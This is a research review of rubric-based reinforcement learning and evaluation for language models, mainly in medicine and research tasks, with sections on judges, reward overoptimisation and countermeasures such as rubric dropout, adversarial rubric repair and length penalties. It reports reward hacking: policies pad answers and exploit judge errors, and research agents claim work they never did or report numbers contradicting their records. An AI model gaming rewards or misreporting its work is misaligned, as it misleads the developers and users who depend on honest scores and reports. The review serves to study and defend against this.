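The disagreement rates and the tags come from physicians, while language models assigned the medical specialties. All the verdicts concern HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Physicians had agreed that these criteria matter, but they evidently didn't always agree on whether an answer met them. How much physicians would disagree about the other 48,000 or so criteria is unknown. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistent grading by the same physician.

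### A model's audit of physicians' criteria

Physicians also wrote the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of 525 conversations based on clinicians' own chats. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had GPT-5.4 check every criterion against RIFT, a taxonomy of eight rubric faults. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6 per cent of the criteria for bundling several demands, and 65.4 per cent for testing the wrong thing or being stricter than the prompt warrants.

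These percentages come from one model, and other models gave very different ones. Across five models, the share of criteria labelled as bundled ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 per cent, and a majority of the five flagged only 11.3 per cent. Agreement between models on which criteria were faulty was 0.08 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much higher, at 0.74 to 0.88, when models graded answers against the criteria. No clinician checked the reported faults, so the audit is weak evidence of how common they are.

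Dixit and Hosseini also tested how bundling affects scores. This experiment is stronger because it didn't rely on a model to find the bundles. The physicians had marked them with two stock phrases, "at least one of the following" and "all of the following", which appear in 372 criteria. The researchers split each bundle into separate criteria that shared its points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same answers.

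Suppose a 6-point criterion covering three warning signs is split into three 2-point criteria, and an answer names one sign. The answer earns 2 points after the split. Before the split, it would have earned 6 points if the criterion required at least one sign, and none if it required all three. Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria, whereas a stricter or more lenient judge would move both in the same direction.

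As predicted, splitting lowered scores on conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, by about 8 points out of 100 in two comparisons and by 15.9 in a third, with GPT-5.4 as judge, and raised scores by 18.9 points on conversations with an "all of" criterion. The two effects partly cancelled over the whole benchmark, where splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The six models stayed in the same order under both of the judges that graded all of them. In a comparison of seven models on fewer conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart changed places under one of the judges.

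Splitting the "at least one of" criteria in MentalHealthBench mostly raised scores, because more than half of them are penalties. An answer with one of several listed faults receives the full penalty before the split but only a fraction of it afterwards.

A stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for training, because GRPO compares answers from the same policy, and these may differ by a single criterion. Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled demands as separate criteria. This seems sensible for "all of" criteria, since judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. Splitting "at least one of" criteria could backfire, because a physician may have wanted one good example, while the split version gives credit for every item on the list. The same incentive made medical policies write such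 long answers. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can say which version better reflects answer quality, and they leave that test to future work.

### Standards that scientists set in advance

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, involved experts before grading began. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned their statements into tasks and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. AI agents then had to do the research and write the papers.

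A paper succeeds only if it meets every condition, and none of the 135 papers from nine agents did. Of these, 114 failed on integrity, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

The scientists set the standards, but GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, judged whether papers met them. Its own papers passed the integrity conditions 11 times out of 15, more often than any other agent's. That could reflect better work or leniency towards its own papers. An all-or-nothing rule also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a rubric had 20 questions and the judge had an independent 3 per cent chance of wrongly failing an honest paper on each one, the paper would fail overall 46 per cent of the time.

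*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Meta, examines what happens when an agent designs an entire benchmark, including the grading criteria. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on tasks the agent produced without human direction. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections. Claude scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence brief and 65.9 on the version built from a detailed specification and a list of sources. Expert direction made the tasks harder, but the evidence that they were valid comes from checks by the same model that designed them. The comparison with no direction rests on a single run in which the agent chose a different subject.

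### Faraday's attempts, ranked by researchers

Falck and colleagues' work on Faraday combines rubric training with the most detailed human check of its judge. Their 310 tasks, called Replica, resemble those of PaperBench, but in each one the agent has to reproduce one figure from a published paper instead of the whole paper. The agent gets an hour, internet access, a seventh of a graphics processor and a copy of the paper with the figure removed. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version. Of the tasks, which come from 100 well-known papers, 242 are for training and 68 are for testing.

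Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubrics without seeing the missing figures, so that they would focus on each paper's claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The five dimensions are:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests that claim
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it worked honestly

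Faraday never sees the rubric. The judge, Codex running GPT-5.5, has the original figure and ten minutes to inspect the agent's files, and it can rerun the code. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1.

Twenty researchers, paid £150 a task plus bonuses, produced 117 rankings of attempts. They didn't know which agent had made each attempt, and they used their own idea of a faithful replication instead of a rubric. The rankings come from two studies with different aims, so they should not be pooled as evidence for one conclusion.

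The larger study tested the rubric judge against 76 rankings by 19 researchers, with each ranking covering six attempts at the same figure. Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed strongly with a simpler judge, the same model with one general prompt for every task. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two rankings and the share of pairs of attempts that this implies they would order the same way. By chance, that share would be 50 per cent.

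| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric judge, two separate runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two separate runs | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two researchers | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a researcher | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a researcher | 0.15 | 58% |

When the two judges ranked a pair in opposite orders, the researchers agreed with the rubric judge 63 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues present this under the heading "Rubric judge reliably captures human taste", which is more than the data support. The study deliberately used disputed tasks, so the judge may do better on ordinary ones. But the researchers' disagreement with each other doesn't fully explain the judge's low agreement with them. A judge that captured the taste researchers share should agree with each of them more often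 than they agree with each other, because it would lack their individual quirks.

The rubric judge's main advantage is consistency. Falck and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores within a training group was noise, and found that averaging three of the rubric judge's verdicts worked as well as averaging eight from the simpler judge. Less noise makes training more stable but doesn't improve the accuracy of the verdicts.

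In the other study, 11 researchers ranked three attempts at a time, one each by Faraday, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex. They preferred Faraday's attempt to Claude's in 80 per cent of the 41 rankings and to Codex's in 88 per cent. They put Faraday first in 29 of the 41 (71 per cent), compared with the third expected by chance. Falck and colleagues included only cases where the judge scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The results therefore show that when the judge scores Faraday much higher, researchers usually agree. Faraday's average advantage on the test tasks was much smaller, at 6 per cent over Claude and 8 per cent over Codex, and nobody has tested whether researchers would notice it.

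The rankings give some support to the judge, but they don't measure how much training improved the agent, because neither study compared Faraday with Qwen3.6-27B, the model it started from.

Falck and colleagues also read the attempts with the largest margins, and their examples suggest that the judge rewarded real differences in the work. One figure tests whether the gains from an AI system improving its own code carry over to other models. Faraday ran a version of that process, whereas the rival agent skipped the search and wrote the supposedly improved system by hand. Researchers behind four of the original papers also gave feedback. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", while another complained that the code was needlessly convoluted.

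### Research plans before and after training

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and asked experts to compare its plans with those of the original model, a comparison that is missing for Faraday.

A language model extracted a research goal from each of a set of published papers and drafted criteria for a good plan, and another model kept the ten best criteria. A typical goal is to design a system that improves the instructions given to language models for using software tools. Some criteria restate requirements in the goal, while others add requirements that aren't in it, such as knowing when to stop revising. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, for example that it must be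 specific, well justified and efficient in cost and effort.

Plans grew much longer in early runs, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words. The model could still reason at length before writing its plan.

In the human study, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The table shows the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained model's plan.

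| Question | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which has sounder experiments? | 72.5% |
| Which would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

On goals where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The average overall mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. These judgments are good evidence that training on a rubric can improve open-ended work, at least when a length limit prevents padding. But the same experts also checked the plans against the rubric, which may have drawn their attention to what it rewards.

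The trained model's plans were also more complicated, probably in part because the training judge made mistakes. Efficiency was one of the seven guidelines, so the problem doesn't seem to be a gap in the rubric. As training went on, the judge gave the plans higher marks for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that wasn't used to compute the reward, gave them lower ones. The experts' answers on feasibility support Claude's marks.

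The total score also showed signs of overoptimisation. The training judge's scores kept rising throughout, but after about step 120 Claude's scores no longer kept up. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the scores given by the weaker training judge. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts rated a version from before the scores diverged. It is unknown how they would have rated a later one.

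The experts also rated 84 per cent of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the criteria that were included, but doesn't show which ones were missing.

For goals from medicine and other sciences, the only evidence comes from three frontier models that graded plans with the rubrics. The plans' scores rose by a relative 12 to 22 per cent. On the machine-learning plans, the models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts', at 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement. The models may still be right about the average improvement if their mistakes on individual plans largely cancel out.

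### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Experts can also contribute examples of good work that a judge should recognise. Researchers at Meta removed sections such as the introduction or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the work, language-model judges preferred the replacements to the originals in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the replacements scored higher every time.

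The rubrics strengthened the preference because they tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise human authors for leaving things out on purpose. This matches the finding on medical answers, where rubrics mostly rewarded adding material. Training with such rubrics as the reward will produce more of this polished but unfocused writing.

The comparison assumes that the published section is better than its replacement. This is plausible because its authors knew the research and had probably revised the text many times. But the reported percentages don't include human judgments of which section was better, and some of the replacements may have been improvements.

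Meta's remedy is to have a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' original text outscores the machine's. Training then uses the new rubrics, and the cycle repeats with the improved writing model. In a small trial, the original sections from five held-out papers scored 4.2 points below the machine-written replacements at first and 2.76 points above them after seven rounds of revision. The risk is that the revised rubrics could favor the originals by rewarding any feature that distinguishes human writing from a model's, whether or not it makes the text better.

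The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 2,200 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as judge. With GPT-5.6 as the test judge, the trained model's lowest score on three of the new rubrics was 9.60, on a scale that sets the human originals at 10. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below the 7.9 that GPT-5.6's own articles received. The training and test judges were different, but their criteria came from the same method, and the researchers acknowledge that these criteria may favour the trained model.

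Only 38 human judgements test the result without those criteria. In blind comparisons, the researchers judged model-written sections of their own papers and preferred the trained model's versions to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. Readers preferred the trained model's stories by 19 to 1. Margins this wide are unlikely to be due to chance. But the people who judged the paper sections had also designed the method, and the comparisons show only that the model improved, not that it writes as well as the experts. In their October paper, Li, Jin and colleagues present training with expert-aligned rubrics as a way to make research agents communicate better with people.

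### Experts who use the system's own rubric

A human study can be large, careful and blind and still share the system's construct. In Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, the AI system took a patient's history, interpreted hearing tests and advised on treatment in simulated consultations. The researchers didn't change the weights of the underlying model, GPT-5. They improved the system through a list of written rules:

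1. The system held a consultation with a simulated patient.
2. A language model scored the consultation on a rubric of 21 items and drew lessons from the result.
3. Another component turned these lessons into rules, kept the useful ones and dropped others.
4. The system repeated the consultation with the updated rules, then moved on to the next of 73 practice cases.

The rubric score had the same role as a reward, although this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The final list had 19 rules.

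The researchers then compared the system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 new cases. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's. They gave the AI the higher overall mark in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale. The AI did significantly better on 20 of the 21 items, all except whether the consultation contained invented information.

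The raters, however, used the same 21 items that had guided the system's development. Some of the rules correspond directly to an item, such as checking that the patient has understood or responding to the patient's emotions. Li, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the source of each transcript doesn't remove this circularity. Blinding prevents raters from favouring people or machines, and using human raters removes the errors of a language-model judge, but neither can detect a rubric gap, because the raters still score only the rubric's items. Also asking the raters which consultation they would prefer for a patient of their own, without any list of items, would have given the study a more independent measure.

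The written rules reveal problems that the ratings did not. On the rubric item for urgent referral, both raters marked a failure in only 1 AI consultation, compared with 17 human ones. Yet under one of the 19 rules, the system should not send a patient back urgently if a specialist has already assessed a sudden symptom, with no exception for a patient who is getting worse. The researchers point out that this could conflict with guidance on treating sudden hearing loss, and that clinicians would have to revise the rule before anyone used the system with patients. Under another rule, the system lists anxiety and depression as diagnoses after high questionnaire scores, which goes beyond an audiologist's usual role. That rule doesn't specify what to do if the patient reports thoughts of self-harm. A clinician can find such problems by reading the rules, which are in plain language, but could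 not have done so if reinforcement learning had stored the same habits in the model's weights.

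## Tests of ways to keep training and evaluation apart

Expert panels are too slow and expensive to grade a policy every few training steps, so researchers have also looked for ways to make rubric scores harder to inflate by changing either the reward or the test.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A criterion that counts at every training step gives the policy a fixed target. If thousands of rubrics include a criterion for well-organised answers, a policy can collect those points by opening every reply with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward.

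At each step, the method drops a set share of a prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the weighted score from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to the prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up. The method needs no extra calls because the judge already grades the whole list in one call.

The name comes from dropout, an older technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that no unit can rely on particular others. Suppose answer A leads answer B by 10 points and each criterion has an even chance of being dropped. The lead then averages 5 points, however many criteria it comes from. If it comes from a single 10-point criterion, it is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, with a standard deviation of 5. If it comes from five 2-point criteria, the standard deviation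 is 2.2, and the lead vanishes on average once in 32 steps. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for improving on many criteria than for exploiting one.

Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout also makes the signal just as noisy for critical advice, such as telling the user to call emergency services, which is a single 10-point criterion in the chest-pain rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count but did not test this.

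Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on RubricHub's medical or science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to test prompts. The medical test was HealthBench Hard, and the science test was 368 ResearchQA prompts that RubricHub doesn't contain.

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for it kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

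| Model size | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: 30% hidden | Medicine: 50% hidden | Science: full rubric | Science: 30% hidden | Science: 50% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. But the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the rubric hidden, the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training on the full rubric. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing, though each comes from a single run.

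Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when the full rubric was used and 16.4 points when half of it was hidden. The peak with the full rubric was 67.5 per cent, well above the later average of 57.4 per cent with dropout. Stopping early would have helped far more than dropout did, but a developer needs a stronger judge or another outside signal to know when to stop.

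Hiding half the rubric also left most of the judge error in place. At step 600, GPT-4o mini credited 41.5 per cent of the medical criteria against the stronger judge's verdict when training used the full rubric, and 37.9 per cent when half was hidden.

Many rubrics list nearly the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the reported comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in both fields and at every model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the second runs of the repeated medical setting. In the first runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

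Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks or permanently remove a bad one. In one training prompt, a parent asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. The 16 criteria for the answer include a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that trains on random halves of this list will still learn to write far more than the parent asked for.

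### Repairing the criteria

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds rubric criteria during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy develops a bad habit, the rubric can start to penalise it. The paper reports gains of up to 8 per cent over fixed rubrics, including on Arena-Hard, which has no rubric. However, because the criteria keep changing, the training score is no longer a consistent measure of progress. The method also works only if the model that writes the criteria detects the habit and classes it as a fault.

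Another team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for gaps before training starts. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places the city in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers deliberately:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
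2. The judge confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a second model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still there.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

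The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubric score favoured it. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.1 per cent across nine sets of pairs, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. A version that wrote out answers without trying to exploit the rubric averaged 72.8 per cent, so the deliberate attack accounts for more than half of the improvement over the directly written rubrics. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings across three policy models.

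These results are stronger evidence that the rubrics are better in general than that they can resist a policy that has trained against them for hundreds of steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite serves as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect that it fails to detect never leads to a new criterion. The penalty for a defect can also be tiny, because all criteria have equal weight and a revision only has to bring the bad answer's score below 1. An answer that fails one criterion in twelve still scores 0.92.

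### Adjusting scores for length

Long answers meet more criteria, and developers can use this to raise a score without making answers more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for adjusting HealthBench scores by the length of the final answer:

**adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500**

On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty per 500 extra characters is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, the newer benchmark based on clinicians' requests. GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench Professional average 3,818 characters and have a raw score of 57.2. They exceed the 2,000-character limit by 1,818 characters, which lowers the score by 5.3 points, to 51.8 after rounding. Answers under the limit gain points at the same rate.

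Anthropic also reports both raw and adjusted scores in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). Each cell in the table gives the raw score first.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 → 56.5 | 57.2 → 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 → 57.0 | 64.1 → 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 → 58.3 | 68.2 → 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 → 57.8 | 73.4 → 59.8 |

Adjusting for length changes which model is ahead. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench before the adjustment but lower after it. Claude Opus 5 has the highest raw scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted scores on both. Comparing Anthropic's scores with OpenAI's is risky because Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. If Anthropic applied the same length penalties, Claude Opus 5's answers would have averaged about 3,600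 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on HealthBench Professional, roughly twice as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a useful test of whether such a penalty would remove the rubric gap, because the paper also measured whether the answers were appropriate for the user. This table applies OpenAI's HealthBench penalty to the paper's average scores and answer lengths. The result is only a rough guide, since the answers are much longer than the ones OpenAI reports.

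| Training reward | Raw coverage | Average length | Adjusted coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 3,000 | 20.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 11,700 | −25.9 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 6,800 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 9,800 | −11.6 | 36.8 |

Unlike the raw score, the length-adjusted score correctly ranks the untrained model above all three trained ones. But halving the length limit raises the adjusted score by almost 28 points, while appropriateness rises by only 1. The adjusted score also ranks the policy with the halved limit above ProRubric, whose answers are longer but considerably more appropriate. A length penalty can therefore reveal that a policy raised its score by writing too much, but a policy can recover most of the lost points just by writing less.

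If the length penalty were part of the reward, a policy could also still gain by naming an item without discussing it. This earned 7.3 points in the paper's editing test and might take 50 characters, for which the HealthBench penalty is only 0.3 points. The formula would also reward very short answers too much. Taken literally, it gives an empty answer 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, more than the untrained Qwen3-32B's real answers scored with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

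### HealthBench Professional as a new test

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress among leading models, because it believes the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling". The adjusted scores of the five models in its system card differ by only 2.5 points on HealthBench and 0.5 on HealthBench Consensus, but by 12.9 on HealthBench Professional. This fits the finding that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets the consensus criteria.

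The new benchmark covers clinical consultations, documentation and research. A model trained on HealthBench would face different prompts and criteria but much the same grading method, in which a language model applies physicians' criteria. Dixit and Hosseini's audit suggested that some of those criteria may also be faulty.

OpenAI also reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions did. This is the right kind of evidence for a successor benchmark, since real progress should appear on several tests, but the system card doesn't give the figures. HealthBench Professional is public, unlike the PaperBench papers that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so developers can train on it or on close imitations.

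### What developers disclose

The academic and company research papers described earlier usually name their training prompts, the source of their criteria and the judge. The two system cards say much less about training for health. The GPT-6 Astra card's section on data and training describes reinforcement learning as a way to teach models to reason, and doesn't mention rubrics. Its HealthBench section explains the length penalty and says the models' prompts contain no details of it. This leaves open whether training rewarded concise answers or used criteria like HealthBench's.

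The same card gives more detail about some of its alignment tests. It identifies tests that OpenAI built after training finished. For one set of attacks on the model's safeguards, according to the card, half the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. The HealthBench section has no comparable statement about prompts, criteria or judges.

According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, a network of physicians reviews the outputs of OpenAI's models, identifies failures and develops evaluation criteria. Such criteria could be used to test models, to reward them during training, or both.

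Anthropic reports the judge and the number of trials for its HealthBench results, but not what the model trained on. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which is too broad to show whether any of the data resembled HealthBench. Readers therefore can't tell how independent the tests are, though none of this is evidence that either company trained on similar rubrics. A few sentences about the source of the prompts, criteria and judges used in health training would largely settle how independent the tests are.

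### A plan for evaluating one trained model

Developers can investigate the source of a gain themselves by combining checks that earlier experiments mostly used separately. For a single trained model, the plan could look like this:

1. Choose the checkpoint using other prompts. Then save one answer from the starting model and one from the trained model to each of 500 held-out prompts, so that every judge grades the same text.
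2. Get two rubrics for each prompt. The author of the training rubrics writes one in the usual way. Someone who has seen neither those rubrics nor the answers writes the other.
3. Have the training judge and a new judge from another company grade every answer with both rubrics. If each judge takes a whole rubric in one call, this requires 4,000 calls.
4. Have two other models compare each pair of answers without a rubric, in both orders.
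5. Give 100 randomly chosen pairs to three experts, who choose the answer they would rather the user received. They see no rubric and don't know which model wrote which answer.

Steps 2 and 3 produce four measurements of the gain. These are invented results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Training criteria | New criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| New judge | 0.17 | 0.06 |

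Moving down a column of the table changes only the judge. With the training criteria, the gain falls by 0.13, which is an estimate of judge error. With the new criteria, it falls by 0.12, so the training judge's errors carry over to criteria it didn't use in training. If the two judges had given the same gain on the new criteria, the problem would more likely be the wording of the training criteria.

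Within a row, only the criteria change. With the new judge, the gain falls from 0.17 on the training criteria to 0.06 on the new ones, which suggests that much of it was specific to the training criteria. But the new criteria might be harder to meet. To check, the developer can grade a larger model from the same family that hasn't trained on rubrics. If that model beats the starting model by 0.20 on the training criteria but only 0.07 on the new ones, the new rubric is less sensitive to improvement in general, which would account for the trained model's smaller gain. If the larger model gains about 0.20 on both, the drop still suggests that much of the trained model's gain was specific to the training criteria.

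Readers can then consider the new judge's results alongside the rubric-free comparisons. In every row below except the last, the training judge's scores show a clear gain on the training criteria.

| New judge, training criteria | New judge, new criteria | Preferred without a rubric | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Gain | Trained model | The answers are better |
| No gain | No gain | Neither | The gain was judge error |
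| Gain | No gain | Neither | The policy learned what one set of criteria rewards |
| Gain | Gain | Starting model | Both rubrics leave out something important, such as brevity |
| No gain | Gain | Trained model | The answers are better, but the training criteria are vague or the new judge applies them too strictly |
| No gain | No gain | Trained model | The answers improved in ways that neither rubric covers |

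Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy with the strong training judge fits the fourth row. It gained about 0.10 on HealthBench, where the criteria and the judge were both new. The training would have looked successful from the four rubric scores alone, but judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

If the change in score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, an average gain of less than about 0.02 over 500 prompts could be chance. A split narrower than 61 to 39 in the experts' judgments of the two models could also be chance. Testing the training method, rather than one model, requires several training runs, since the repeated run in *Rubric Dropout* differed from the first by 3 points.

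The models and the experts may also disagree. If the models prefer the trained answers and the experts don't, the models may share a bias toward thorough, polished text, as the judges in Meta's study of paper sections appeared to. The developer should usually go with the experts' choice, but experts can miss factual errors, especially in long answers, so the developer should have another expert check the claims in the disputed pairs before deciding.
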